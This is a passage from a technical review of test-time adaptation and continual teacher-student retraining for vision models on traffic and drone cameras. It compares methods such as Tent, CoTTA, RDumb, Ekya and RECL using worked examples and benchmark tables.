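Suppose a feature has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 in training, and its typical value drops to 6 at night. Normalizing with the stored statistics gives (6 − 10) / 2 = −2, a value that the later layers rarely received in training. Normalizing with the night batch's own mean of 6 returns the typical value to 0.

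The same step can erase evidence of the class. If the feature responds strongly to trucks, a batch of only trucks might have a mean of 13. The stored statistics give a typical truck a value of 1.5, which helps the later layers recognise it. Using the batch's own mean instead gives that truck a value of 0, the value of an average object. The step removes a shift in the mean whether darkness or a convoy of trucks caused it.

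One compromise is to average the stored and new statistics. With equal weights and a standard deviation of 2 in both, the night value becomes −1 and the truck value 0.75, so the layer makes half the correction for night and keeps half the evidence of the truck. Maharana and colleagues list choosing the weights as a limitation because it must be done without labels.

Small batches make the estimated statistics noisier. If each image supplies one value of the feature, the mean of four independent images has a standard error of 2 / √4 = 1, half the feature's standard deviation. The method also has no effect on most vision transformers, including DINOv3-S, because their layers normalise each image separately and store no statistics from training.

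### Tent and the entropy of predictions

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, went a step further and trained part of the network during use. Their training signal is entropy, a measure of how uncertain a prediction is:

H = −Σ p_c × log p_c

The sum runs over the classes, and p_c is the probability that the model gives to class c. With natural logarithms, a prediction of 60% "car" and 40% "truck" has an entropy of 0.67, and one of 90% and 10% has an entropy of 0.33. For each batch, Tent works as follows:

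1. Compute μ and σ from the batch in every normalisation layer, and use them to make the predictions.
2. Return the predictions and calculate their average entropy.
3. Work backwards through the network to find how a small change in each γ and β would change the entropy. Engineers call this calculation backpropagation.
4. Move each γ and β a small step in the direction that lowers the entropy:

new γ = old γ − η × ∂H/∂γ

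The learning rate η sets the size of each update. An update takes effect from the next batch, so the program needs only one forward and one backward pass per batch. Tent changes only the γ and β values, which make up less than 1% of the network's weights. It leaves the other weights unchanged because they are the only remaining record of the training images.

The method relies on the fact that a model's confident predictions are generally more accurate than its uncertain ones. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues tested it on ImageNet-C, a set of ordinary photographs with 15 kinds of digital corruption, such as noise, blur and artificial fog. Its accuracy was 56.0%, compared with 50.1% for recomputing the statistics alone.

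Tent failed when the model was wrong on most images before it adapted. A network trained on handwritten digits recognised 28.7% of the digits in photographs of house numbers, and Tent lowered this to 20.2%. A method that also trained on the labelled source images reached 61.3%.

Another weakness of the loss is that entropy is zero whenever one class receives all the probability, even if that class is wrong. A model that labels every image "car" with complete confidence therefore gets the best possible score.

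### CoTTA's averaged teacher and restored weights

The ImageNet-C test reset Tent before each kind of corruption, but a camera in service gets no such resets. In *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022) removed the resets and designed CoTTA to keep a model stable as conditions change. CoTTA updates all the weights rather than only γ and β.

CoTTA uses a moving-average teacher like the one in the previous section, but has no labelled source images to stabilize the student's training. If the original model has low confidence in its prediction for an image, the teacher makes predictions for up to 32 randomly altered versions of the image and averages them. CoTTA then trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities.

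After each update, the program also returns a random 1% of the student's weights to their original values:

W = M × W₀ + (1 − M) × W

At each update, each weight in the student model has a 1% chance of being reset to its original value. After 69 updates, about half the weights have been reset at least once. This limits how far the student can drift from the original model, but it discards useful changes along with harmful ones.

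On CIFAR-10-C, a set of small corrupted photographs in ten classes, Tent without resets reached 79.3% accuracy. An averaged teacher reached 81.7%, adding averaging over altered images raised this to 82.6%, and also restoring weights raised it to 83.8%.

A test on real photographs shows the difference over time. Wang, Fink and colleagues ran a segmentation network trained on street scenes in clear weather on 400 images each of fog, night, rain and snow, and repeated the sequence ten times. They scored it by mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is calculated by dividing the number of pixels that both the prediction and the true labels assign to a class by the number that either assigns to it, then averaging over all classes.

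The unadapted network averaged 56.7. Tent started level with it but dropped to 47.8 by the tenth round, while CoTTA scored 58.6 in both the first round and the last. CoTTA's gain is modest for a method that stores two networks and processes many images several times. The test also repeats the same 1,600 pictures, so it is less varied than its length suggests.

Tent's decline has two causes that reinforce each other. Error accumulation makes its predictions worse, and catastrophic forgetting erases what the model learned from labelled training images, which might have corrected those predictions.

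### Training on a second task

Test-time training avoids pseudo-labels by giving the network a task whose answer is already in the image. Before launch, an engineer trains a shared encoder with two heads. One head performs the main task, such as classification. The other might predict how far an image has been rotated or, as in a masked autoencoder, rebuild hidden patches.

During use, the program hides parts of a new frame, rebuilds them, compares them with the originals and updates the encoder to reduce the error. The main head then makes its prediction from the updated encoder. The hidden pixels come from the frame itself, so the rebuilding task always has correct answers. The method depends on whether progress on this task also helps the main task, and Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues warn that too much progress can interfere. In their comparison on CIFAR-10-C, test-time training reached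 82.5% accuracy, recomputed statistics 82.7% and Tent 85.7%.

Video suits this approach because consecutive frames are similar. *Remembering by Reconstructing* (Swinnen and Tuytelaars, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which training on recent frames improved predictions for frames nearby in time and worsened them for distant ones. At night, losing some accuracy on daylight images does no immediate harm, but it becomes a problem if the model cannot recover by morning.

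### The survey's comparison

Maharana and colleagues compiled published results for many methods, some of which are shown in the table below. RMT is an averaged-teacher method with a memory of earlier images and a loss that is less sensitive to wrong pseudo-labels. The first three columns give accuracy in percent, converted from the survey's error rates, and the last gives mIoU on ACDC, the set of fog, night, rain and snow photographs.

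| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C | ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 56.5 | 53.5 | 18.0 | 56.7 |
| Recomputed statistics | 79.6 | 64.2 | 34.8 | 55.3 |
| Tent | 79.3 | 65.8 | 37.5 | 54.2 |
| CoTTA | 83.8 | 69.5 | 43.8 | 59.3 |
| RMT | 86.1 | 70.6 | 45.2 | 60.3 |

The large gains are all on synthetic corruptions. CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C apply the same 15 digital effects to clean photographs, here at full strength. On ACDC, which has real weather and darkness, RMT gains 3.6 points. Hybrid-TTA, the best method the survey lists for ACDC, gains 5.5 points to reach 62.2. Recomputed statistics and Tent both do worse than no adaptation on this dataset, largely because the segmentation network is a transformer with almost no batch normalisation.

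Synthetic results are a weak guide to a real camera in any case, as the ImageNet-ES experiments with camera settings showed.

Some of the survey's figures also differ from those in the original papers. The survey lists Tent at 65.8% on CIFAR-100-C, but Wang, Fink and colleagues measured 39.1% when Tent ran through all the corruptions without being reset, compared with 53.6% for their unadapted network. For CoTTA on ImageNet-C, the survey lists 43.8%, while they reported 37.0%. The order of the methods is plausible, but a difference of one or two points between rows means little.

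### Collapse on long streams

Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, tested what happens when adaptation continues for much longer. They define collapse as accuracy falling below that of the same model without adaptation. Their benchmark, Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC), applies two digital corruptions to each image and gradually strengthens one while weakening the other. Difficulty stays constant, so a falling score is caused by the adaptation method rather than harder images. Each run has 7.5 million images, ten times as many as the usual test.

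Their own method, RDumb, adapts the model and resets it to its original weights after every 1,000 batches. It uses a loss from an earlier method, EATA, that includes only predictions that are fairly certain and unlike the recent average. EATA itself has no resets but penalises changes from the original weights. The table gives accuracy in percent for a ResNet-50 at three levels of difficulty.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
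|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Recomputed statistics | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| EATA | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

Tent and CoTTA both collapsed, although CoTTA has a mechanism meant to prevent it. Recomputing the statistics did not cause collapse, because this method starts again with every batch, so errors cannot accumulate. EATA did not collapse here, but it did with a vision transformer at medium difficulty, scoring 38.5% compared with 42.0% without adaptation. RDumb scored 50.2%.

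Resets work because the model adapts faster than it degrades. With EATA's loss and no weight penalty, accuracy on a new corruption peaked after about 200 batches and then declined more slowly than it had risen. The model therefore quickly regains any accuracy it loses when it returns to its original weights. But adaptation can still reduce accuracy between resets. With one small transformer on the hardest images, RDumb scored 8.0%, below the unadapted model's 9.3%.

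Press and colleagues also looked for a sign that accuracy was about to collapse. The adapted weights grew over time, but they grew dramatically only after accuracy had collapsed, so an operator could not use their size to predict the collapse.

Even this benchmark is short compared with the time a camera spends in use. A stream of 60 object crops per second, the rate in Ryu and colleagues' experiments, produces 7.5 million images in about 35 hours. At that rate, RDumb would reset the model every 18 minutes.

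### Averaged teachers only delay the problem

Maharana and colleagues recommend teacher-student methods by default where memory allows. They describe an averaging factor of 0.999 as a robust choice that prevents the teacher from collapsing. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, dispute this. Their argument starts from the teacher's weights after n updates:

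teacher = βⁿ × original weights + (1 − β) × Σ βⁿ⁻ⁱ × student weights after update i

Here β is the averaging factor, and the sum covers all updates so far. With β = 0.999, the original weights make up less than 1% of the teacher after 5,000 updates. From then on, the teacher is almost entirely an average of past students, including their errors, and it produces the pseudo-labels used to train the next student.

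Sójka and colleagues propose setting β to 1, which freezes the teacher. The teacher still makes mistakes, but they no longer grow. But the student can learn something new, because it must give consistent outputs for different altered versions of an image, and it often becomes more accurate than its teacher.

The tests used five long streams: CCC and four shorter benchmarks, each of the four repeated 20 times. Two of the shorter benchmarks have synthetic corruptions, and the other two contain drawings, paintings and similar images. The table gives average accuracy in percent. AdaContrast is a teacher-student method that also trains the model to produce similar embeddings for two altered versions of the same image.

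| Method | Batches of 10 | Batches of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 36.4 | 36.4 |
| Recomputed statistics | 42.1 | 46.4 |
| Tent | 14.5 | 17.4 |
| CoTTA, averaged teacher | 16.9 | 42.7 |
| CoTTA, frozen teacher | 42.1 | 45.1 |
| AdaContrast, averaged teacher | 26.0 | 38.2 |
| AdaContrast, frozen teacher | 48.8 | 50.4 |
| EATA | 47.6 | 50.5 |
| RDumb | 46.2 | 53.3 |

In tests of four methods on five streams with two batch sizes, averaged teachers ended at least one point below the unadapted model in 21 of 40 cases. Frozen teachers did so in three cases, all with small batches. On long streams, the evidence supports the view of Sójka and colleagues more than the survey's recommendation.

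Freezing the teacher lowered CoTTA's accuracy from 52.8% to 35.4% on the repeated ImageNet-C stream with batches of 64, because the student could no longer move far from the original model. But the advantage of a moving teacher may be temporary. A teacher with β = 0.9999 did better than a frozen one over 20 repetitions of ImageNet-C but far worse over 100.

In the table, CoTTA with a frozen teacher does no better on average than the simpler method of recomputing the statistics, which requires no training. RDumb's resets give the best result with large batches.

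### Small batches and correlated frames

Batch size alone can decide whether a method works. On the repeated ImageNet-C stream, CoTTA with its averaged teacher scored 52.8% with batches of 64 and 3.8% with batches of 10. Smaller batches give noisier statistics. Going from 64 to 10 also means more than six times as many updates on the same images, and each update can add an error. An edge server that must answer within milliseconds cannot wait to collect 64 independent images.

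Most benchmarks also shuffle the classes, so that each batch contains a mixture. A real camera at a red light may send a whole batch showing the same few cars. This is the same problem as in the truck example, and it affects the loss as well as the statistics. If every image in the batch shows a car, making the model more likely to predict "car" lowers the entropy, and the change remains when pedestrians cross.

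Researchers simulate this by drawing each batch's class mix from a Dirichlet distribution with one parameter, δ. A small δ produces batches dominated by a single class, and a large one produces balanced batches. Maharana and colleagues describe two methods built for such streams. NOTE computes statistics for each image separately. RoTTA keeps a memory of recent images with roughly equal numbers from each class, but it has to sort them by predicted class, so the memory becomes unbalanced when the predictions are wrong.

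RoTTA handles correlation but was not stable over time, scoring 1.1% on CCC in the long-stream tests. As Sójka and colleagues sorted CIFAR-10-C more strongly by class, methods with a frozen teacher did better than the original versions but also lost accuracy.

### Charging for computing time

A conventional test waits for the method to finish before supplying the next image, but a camera keeps sending frames. *Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints* (2023) therefore proposes testing methods on a stream that runs at constant speed. A method that takes three times as long as the interval between batches can adapt to only one batch in three. It may still score best if each update helps enough to make up for the ones it misses.

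*Tempora* (2026) extends the idea with three measures that consider both whether a prediction is correct and when it arrives. It cites a method that cleans up each image with a generative diffusion model and takes 810 times as long as ordinary inference. If a network normally needs 10 milliseconds per image, this method would take 8.1 seconds. That might be acceptable for a nightly count of animals, but it is too slow for a traffic signal.

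Backpropagation accounts for much of the extra time and memory, so some methods use only forward passes. The simplest method is to recompute the statistics. FOA, also in the survey, adds a few adjustable inputs to a transformer, tries variations of them and keeps those that work best, without changing any weights.

For segmentation, Fotiou, Mygdalis and Pitas (2026), in *TestMate*, correct the output instead of the model. A small foundation model, FastSAM, outlines objects and their parts in each frame without naming them. TestMate then takes these outlines in order of size, smallest first:

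1. Find the class that the original network assigned to most pixels inside the outline.
2. Among the remaining pixels, select those with above-average uncertainty, using the majority's pixels for the average.
3. Blend the scores of the selected pixels with the majority's average scores. If 90% of the outline already has the majority class, the majority's scores count for 90% of the blend.
4. Leave corrected regions alone when processing larger outlines, so that a car does not absorb the cyclist in front of it.

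TestMate adapts the model without backpropagation and carries nothing over from one frame to the next, so errors cannot accumulate and the first frame benefits as much as the thousandth. Fotiou and colleagues used real street images to test a network trained on video-game images. TestMate raised the network's mIoU from 36.7 to 39.6, compared with 37.2 for Tent and 36.8 for CoTTA. DIGA, an earlier method that also avoids backpropagation, reached 41.3 on its own and 42.2 with TestMate.

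The average does not show the drop for trains, a rare class. Their score fell from 6.4 to 1.9, while the score for people rose from 54.1 to 58.0. Majority voting may explain the drop, since it can only spread the label that most of an object already has. If the network labels most of a train as a bus, TestMate labels the rest as a bus too.

### Anchors that errors cannot move

Two methods from May 2026 use labelled material prepared before launch to keep adaptation on course. Swinnen and Tuytelaars apply test-time training to video but allow it to change only a handful of numbers. They train a base model with labels, then add a separate set of small adapters for each known domain, also with labels. During use, the weights are:

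base weights + c₁ × adapter 1 + c₂ × adapter 2 + …

The program hides patches in recent frames, rebuilds them, and adjusts only the coefficients c to improve the result. An adapter trained on one domain is worse at rebuilding images from another, and this forgetting shows which adapter fits those frames. The main head uses sharpened coefficients. For example, two adapters with coefficients of 0.6 and 0.4 get weights of 73% and 27%.

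One update every 16 frames is enough, because neighbouring frames are alike and there are few numbers to learn. The method suits recurring drift because summer footage does not alter the winter adapter, so the program can raise that adapter's coefficient when winter returns. The robot system described earlier also keeps a library of adapters, but it uses drift signals to decide when to change them.

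Swinnen and Tuytelaars test the method on action recognition across eight fixed camera set-ups and on segmentation during a continuous walk through five environments. The second test is more realistic than shuffled corruptions because it includes gradual transitions and places absent from the training data. Its labels come from another model, SAM3, so it measures agreement with SAM3 rather than with human annotators. An operator would need labelled or teacher-labelled footage from every important condition before the method could help.

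In *Dance Across Shifts*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) address the unreliable pseudo-labels by using generated images whose labels are known. Before launch, an image generator produces a few clear pictures of each class. During use, the program gives these pictures the style of the current batch. A Fourier transform splits each image into amplitude, which mostly holds colour and texture, and phase, which mostly holds shapes and layout. The program combines the amplitude of a camera image with the phase of a generated one, then matches the means and standard deviations of early features.

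The model can then train on, for example, a generated picture of a truck in tonight's light with the correct label "truck". WildFiT's pasted animal cut-outs work the same way. Zhu and colleagues still use pseudo-labels for the camera images in part of the training, so wrong predictions can become training labels there. The generated pictures typically show one object on a clean background, and restyling does not make vehicles small, partly hidden or seen from a camera on a pole.

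### Choosing settings and keeping a way back

A learning rate that works on one stream can ruin a model on another. When Sójka and colleagues multiplied CoTTA's rate by ten, its accuracy on the repeated CIFAR-10-C stream fell from 56.0% to 10.3%, which is about chance for ten classes. With a frozen teacher, accuracy fell from 68.3% to 51.9%. EATA ignores predictions whose uncertainty is above a threshold. At the loosest threshold Press and colleagues tried, its accuracy fell almost to chance, but RDumb did not collapse at the same setting.

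RDumb's reset interval was easier to choose. On four corruptions that Press and colleagues set aside for tuning, accuracy was 42.1% with a reset every 125 batches, 46.7% with one every 1,000 and 46.4% with one every 2,000. They needed labels for this comparison, which an operator does not have for future footage. The best interval for a street at dusk could also differ from one chosen on shuffled photographs.

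As with adaptation before launch, the operator can choose settings on labelled footage from existing cameras, but here they have to play the footage back in its original order, at its original speed and with the batch size the server will use. The trial should run well beyond the planned reset interval and cover day, night and quiet periods. It should also test the frozen model and recomputed statistics, since both beat Tent on the long streams.

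During deployment, the operator can keep the original model and run it on the audit images alongside the adapted one. Sójka and colleagues track the negative flip rate, the share of images that the original model classifies correctly and the adapted one gets wrong. This rate usually rose as the stream continued with averaged teachers, but stayed level with frozen ones. Suppose the original model is right on 160 of 200 audited objects and the adapted one is right on 164, with 12 negative flips. Adaptation has corrected 16 objects and introduced errors on 12. If most of those 12 are buses, the overall gain of two percentage points does not make up for the harm to a bus count.

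If a model learns from its input, anyone who controls that input can influence what it learns. Keeping a copy of the original weights lets the operator undo such changes, as well as those caused by the model's own mistakes. On a ResNet, Tent changes only the normalisation layers, so the copy needs to include only those layers, and a hundred cameras can share one network, each with its own small set of γ and β values.

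Camera operators most need a comparison between an adapting detector and a frozen copy on the same frames, over several months of ordinary footage from a fixed camera. No published test makes this comparison. The existing tests mainly cover classification and segmentation, and their longest streams consist of altered photographs.

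## Retraining small models continually with a larger model as teacher

In continual retraining, a large model (the teacher) labels data for a small one (the student). The teacher is too slow to process every frame, so it labels a small sample, and the student trains on those labels every few seconds or minutes. The teacher's weights stay fixed, so the student's mistakes cannot affect later labels, whereas in test-time adaptation a model learns from its own predictions and its errors can build up. The main drawback of continual retraining is the computing power it takes.

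### The retraining loop

A typical system repeats five steps:

1. The camera or edge server collects a sample of recent frames, for example one in 30.
2. The teacher labels the sampled frames.
3. A scheduler chooses the training settings, such as the number of epochs, the number of layers to change and the share of the sample to use.
4. The program trains a copy of the student on the labelled frames.
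5. The program replaces the current student with the new one. Some systems first check that the new one does better on labelled frames.

The choice of frames matters because neighbouring ones are nearly identical. Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *EdgeSync*, score each frame by how uncertain the student's prediction is and how recent the frame is:

score = α × entropy + β × timeliness

The edge server sends only the highest-scoring frames to a cloud server, which labels them, retrains the student and returns only the weights that changed. Dong and colleagues report accuracy about 3.4% higher than existing methods and about 10% higher than traditional ones.

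Their timeliness formula is 1 / (1 + exp(−t / T)), where t is the frame's age and T is the time since the last retraining. As printed, it gives 0.50 to a new frame and 0.73 to a frame of age T. The text describes the opposite, so anyone who reimplements the method should check the sign.

Selecting frames by the student's uncertainty also tends to leave its confident mistakes on the edge server. If the student confidently labels every new scooter "bicycle", those frames get low uncertainty scores and the teacher may never process them. Adding some random frames to the sample would catch some of these mistakes.

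### Sharing a GPU between inference and training

A site that keeps its video on the premises has to run inference and retraining on the same edge server. *Ekya* (Bhardwaj, Xia and colleagues, 2022) schedules both jobs on such a server. While retraining takes up GPU time, inference has to skip frames and loses accuracy, so retraining raises overall accuracy only if the new student model is ready early enough to make up for the loss.

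Suppose a student is 70% accurate and the scheduler plans in windows of 200 seconds. Retraining for 50 seconds lowers accuracy to 64% during retraining and raises it to 78% afterwards. The average over the window is 0.25 × 64% + 0.75 × 78% = 74.5%. A more thorough configuration that takes 150 seconds and reaches 82% averages 68.5%, which is worse than the 70% from not retraining.

Ekya estimates the accuracy of each candidate configuration by training it for a few epochs on a small part of the data and extrapolating. With five epochs on 10% of the data, the estimates had a median error of 5.8%. The scheduler then moves a small share of GPU time, such as a tenth of a GPU, from one job to a more promising one. Planning for ten streams on eight GPUs took 9.4 seconds of each 200-second window.

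Ekya maximises accuracy only within the current window. This undervalues thorough training at a fixed camera, where the same light may last for hours and the benefits of that training would continue through many later windows.

The tests of Ekya used dashcam images from Cityscapes and Waymo, and 24-hour recordings from fixed cameras at a building and five traffic intersections. The student was a ResNet-18 and the teacher a ResNeXt-101. The baseline used one training configuration throughout and split the GPU between inference and training in fixed proportions. Ekya was up to 29% more accurate than the baseline. In a simulator that replayed measured training runs, the baseline needed four times as many GPUs to match Ekya's accuracy.

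On real hardware, with a target accuracy of 75% on Cityscapes, Ekya and the best version of the baseline scheduler each supported two streams on one V100 server GPU. On two GPUs, Ekya supported eight streams and the baseline supported four.

Microsoft's reported accuracy drop of up to 22% for models in the field appears to come from a smaller test in the same project. The researchers joined dashcam images from one Cityscapes city into ten windows and compared three ResNet-18s on the last five. The first was trained on other cities, the second was trained once on the first five windows, and the third was continually retrained on the latest images. The third was up to 22% more accurate than the others. The figure is therefore the largest gap between a retrained model and one that wasn't retrained, over about 17 minutes of video from a moving car. It is weak evidence of how much accuracy a fixed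 camera loses. Bhardwaj and colleagues also do not specify whether the 22% and the 29% are percentage points or relative gains.

A larger network, ResNet-101, trained only once on the first five windows, nearly matched the continually retrained ResNet-18, although it runs 13 times slower. This fits Ryu and colleagues' later result, in which a frozen DINOv3-S beat Ekya and three similar systems.

### Reusing earlier models

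Retraining always lags behind a sudden change, because the system must first collect frames of the new scene, label them and train. Khani, Ananthanarayanan and colleagues (2023) show this in *RECL* with a car that enters a tunnel 40 seconds into a video, using a system that updates its models every 30 seconds. At 60 seconds, the server had frames from inside the tunnel, and switching to a suitable earlier model restored much of the accuracy. Retraining took until about 120 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels 1.1 kilometres in those 80 seconds, so it would leave a shorter tunnel before the retrained model arrived.

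The accuracy lost to a delay in updating the student depends on how long each scene lasts. Suppose an outdated student is 60% accurate and an updated one is 80% accurate. If the scene changes every five minutes and each update takes 80 seconds, the student is outdated 27% of the time, and average accuracy is 74.7%. If the scene changes only at dawn and dusk, the same delay lowers average accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

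RECL keeps a "model zoo", a library of students trained on earlier footage from any of the cameras. When a camera sends new frames, a small gating network picks the ten models it predicts will be most accurate on them. The teacher labels the frames, and a safety check scores these ten models, the camera's current student and its most recently retrained one. RECL sends the best one to the camera and starts further training from it. The scheduler divides training into turns of about a second and gives each turn to the camera whose accuracy rose fastest in its last turn. Unlike Ekya's scheduler, it needs no separate trial runs.

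The experiments used 71 hours of driving videos from YouTube. For object detection, the student was YOLOX-Nano and the teacher was YOLOX-X, which has about 100 times as many weights. The baselines included a system that retrains each camera's model in turn, Ekya's scheduler, and ODIN, which picks earlier models by visual similarity. With eight cameras on one GPU, RECL's mAP was 9.0% higher than the next best system's. In image classification, its accuracy was up to 7.4% higher. Both differences are probably in percentage points, since Khani and colleagues write scores as "35% mAP". The baselines needed at least 3.2 times as much computing power to match RECL.

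Reusing earlier models helps most when accuracy is lowest. In the worst 1% of video segments, mAP was at most 7 with retraining alone and at most 24 with an idealised form of reuse that always picks the best earlier model with no overhead.

The accuracy of the models chosen from the library rose for about four hours before levelling off, by which time the system had processed 32 hours of video. Pruning later shrank the library from 830 models to about 150 without reducing accuracy. However, pruning deletes models rarely chosen in the last 3,000 selections, which cover about a day of streaming in this set-up. A model for snow would be deleted long before the next winter, so an operator who expects seasonal drift should archive some models separately.

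### Grouping cameras that drift together

When rain starts, every camera at an intersection needs a similar update, but Ekya and RECL train a separate student for each camera. *ECCO* (He, Kossmann and colleagues, 2025) trains one student for the whole group.

A camera that detects drift sends the server frames, its location, the time and a copy of its current student model. The server looks for groups whose members sent requests from nearby at about the same time, and tests each group's model on the new frames. The camera joins the group with the best model if that model is at least as accurate as the camera's own. After each window, the server tests the group's model on every member's frames and removes any camera whose accuracy has dropped by more than a set proportion. In a simulated drive, this procedure separated a car that entered a tunnel from two others that stayed on the city road.

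Groups of different sizes cause a problem for schedulers that maximise total accuracy. Suppose the same amount of training would raise accuracy by 10 points for a group of four cameras and by 15 points for a camera on its own. The totals are 40 and 15, so the group gets the GPU until its progress slows, and the single camera has to wait. ECCO maximises this instead:

α × (weighted average of the groups' accuracies) + accuracy of the worst group

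A group of n cameras has weight n^β, where β is at most 1. With β = 0, every group counts equally. The second term gives extra GPU time to the worst-performing group, and α sets the balance between the two terms.

The main test used six traffic cameras from the CityFlow dataset, with the smallest YOLO11 model as the student and the largest as the teacher. With the same GPUs and bandwidth, ECCO's mAP for object detection was 6.7% to 16.6% higher than the baselines' (Ekya, RECL and a simple system that divides resources equally). For instance segmentation, which outlines each object, the gain was 9.3% to 18.1%. The headline range of 6.7% to 18.1% combines the two tasks, and He and colleagues do not say whether the gains are relative or in percentage points.

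The claim that ECCO supports 3.3 times as many cameras as RECL at the same accuracy comes from a different test, with up to 22 simulated cameras in one town of the CARLA driving simulator. Real cameras across a city are likely to have less in common, so the gain there would probably be smaller.

RECL was probably at a disadvantage in these tests because He and colleagues built its library from the first two minutes of each camera's video, whereas the library in the original experiments kept improving until it had drawn on 32 hours of video. On the other hand, they did not count the computing time RECL needs to maintain the library.

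Grouping cameras helps only when they film similar scenes. He and colleagues simulated sudden rain at three sets of three cameras. A shared model's mAP was up to 11.9% higher than that of separate models when the cameras' views overlapped, but hardly higher when the views were unrelated.

### A stored base model for drones and dashcams

The computers in drones and dashcams have little processing power but a fair amount of memory, and they often lack a reliable connection to a server. *DaCapo* (2024), which describes a system for single autonomous devices, notes that Ekya and RECL require mid-size to cloud-scale servers. In *Remembrall*, Ramanujam, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested both on a Jetson Nano, a small computer found in drones. Ekya spent 84% of the GPU's time on retraining, and RECL spent 71% of its computing time on maintaining its library. Ekya's median accuracy was 60% lower than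 on a V100, and RECL's was 54% lower.

Part of the cost comes from overfitting to the last scene. A student that always continues from its latest weights has adapted to that scene's light, layout and unusual objects, and it must unlearn them before it can fit the next one. Remembrall therefore stores two models. The base model holds what the scenes have in common, and the specialised model handles the current scene. Every 30 seconds, inference pauses while the program trains a new specialised model from the base, usually for two to six seconds. The program then moves the base slightly towards the result:

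new base = (1 − ε) × old base + ε × specialised model

ε is 0.3 if the scene resembles the previous one and 0.05 otherwise, so a brief drive through a tunnel changes the base much less than a long stretch of motorway.

Ramanujam and colleagues tested this on 50 artificial videos made of 30-second clips. Each video switched briefly to a second scene, returned to the first, then moved to a third and stayed there. When the base model took on each update in full, accuracy dropped on returning to the first scene. A fixed ε of 0.1 avoided this drop but adapted slowly to the third scene, while the variable ε handled both changes. All versions lost accuracy at first in each new scene, and the researchers list abrupt changes as an open problem. They also warn that rare or new classes may benefit less from the base model.

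Such short training works only with well-chosen examples. The program discards objects whose embeddings are close to those of objects it has already kept, then sends the teacher the 5% on which the base model is least certain. Without this selection, median accuracy fell from 69.3% to 39.7%.

The main evaluation used more than 50 hours of drone and dashcam footage from YouTube. Remembrall's median accuracy was 42.7% to 45.1% higher than Ekya's and 18.1% to 26.8% higher than RECL's. It is unclear whether these figures are percentage points or relative gains. If Remembrall scored 70%, a gain of 45.1 points would put Ekya at about 25%, while a relative gain of 45.1% would put it at about 48%.

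Ramanujam and colleagues gave the baselines some advantages, including perfect model selection with no overhead for RECL. But they ran the comparison on hardware far weaker than Ekya and RECL need. Both performed well on the V100, so the result is not a reason to replace them on a roadside server with a strong GPU.

### A GPU budget

A V100 runs YOLOX-Nano at 312 frames per second, so without retraining, one GPU could serve 20 cameras that each send 15 frames per second. Khani and colleagues found that Ekya and a similar system spent 70% to 90% of their computing power on retraining, which would reduce the number of cameras to between two and six.

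| Arrangement | GPU use | Cameras per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 5% per camera | 20 |
| Retraining takes 70% of the computing power | 16.7% per camera | 6 |
| Retraining takes 90% | 50% per camera | 2 |
| One student for all cameras, at the 90% rate | 5% per camera, plus 45% in total | 11 |
| One update an hour instead of every 30 seconds, at the 90% rate | 5.4% per camera | 18 |

The row with 11 cameras is based on the assumption that a shared student needs no more training than a separate one. He et al. found something close to this with three drones flying in formation, where one GPU training a shared model did about as well as three GPUs training separate models.

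In the last row, each update takes 13.5 seconds of GPU time (45% of 30 seconds). This arrangement is realistic for many fixed cameras. Khani and colleagues chose driving videos because the scenes change quickly. They expect traffic-light cameras to need an update only every few hours, when the light or weather changes.

However, inference for 18 cameras already takes 90% of a GPU's time, which leaves 10% for updates. If rain reaches all the cameras at once, 18 separate updates require 243 seconds of GPU time, which would take about 40 minutes at that share. A single shared update would take just over two minutes. Grouping cameras therefore saves more time during a sudden change than average GPU use suggests.

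### Sending frames and models over a network

Retraining in the cloud frees the edge server's GPU, but the network can then become the bottleneck. Bhardwaj and colleagues give an example with eight cameras and a retraining window of 400 seconds. Sampling 10% of a 4-megabit-per-second stream produces 160 megabits per camera. Over a 4G connection, uploading the eight samples at 5.1 megabits per second takes 251 seconds, and downloading eight ResNet-18s of 398 megabits each at 17.5 megabits per second takes another 182 seconds. The total of 433 seconds exceeds the window even if training is instantaneous.

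A smaller student would shorten only the downloads. YOLOX-Nano's 0.91 million weights occupy about 29 megabits at four bytes each, so the eight downloads would take 13 seconds, but the uploads would still take 251 seconds.

ECCO reduces uploads by having each camera in a group of n send one nth of the frames. It is also designed to give each group bandwidth in proportion to its GPU time, so that cameras don't send more frames than the server can use. In a small test with two cameras sharing 3 megabits per second, average mAP was 32.1 with this allocation and 30.4 with an equal split. In the CityFlow detection test, ECCO reached an mAP of about 40 with 25% to 33% of the baselines' bandwidth.

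### Scores that measure agreement with the teacher

The experiments with Ekya, RECL and Remembrall use a large model's labels as "ground truth", so the reported accuracy is the rate at which the student's predictions match a teacher's. Bhardwaj and colleagues compared their teacher's labels with human ones on part of the data and found them very similar. The paper by He and colleagues does not specify whose labels they used for scoring.

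If a student agrees with its teacher on 85% of objects and the teacher is right on 90%, the student's true accuracy can be anywhere from 75%, if it copies all the teacher's mistakes, to 95%, if it correctly labels every object the teacher gets wrong.

Retraining tends to push the student towards the lower end of this range. If the teacher labels every delivery van "truck", each round of training makes the student more likely to do the same, so its score rises while its true accuracy falls. A frozen model that had learned from human labels would lose points for labelling the vans correctly. The experiments are therefore good evidence on how to make a student follow its teacher efficiently, but weaker evidence that retraining is better than leaving a model unchanged.

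The same shift can also reduce the teacher's accuracy, for example by causing it to miss pedestrians in fog. RECL's safety check cannot detect such errors because it uses the teacher's labels.

Before starting continual retraining, an operator can measure the teacher's accuracy on each class using human-labelled audit images from the site. If the teacher is no better than the current student at recognising buses, its labels are unlikely to improve the bus count, and people will have to label some buses instead.

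## Fine-tuning on labels from the site and deciding whether to release the update

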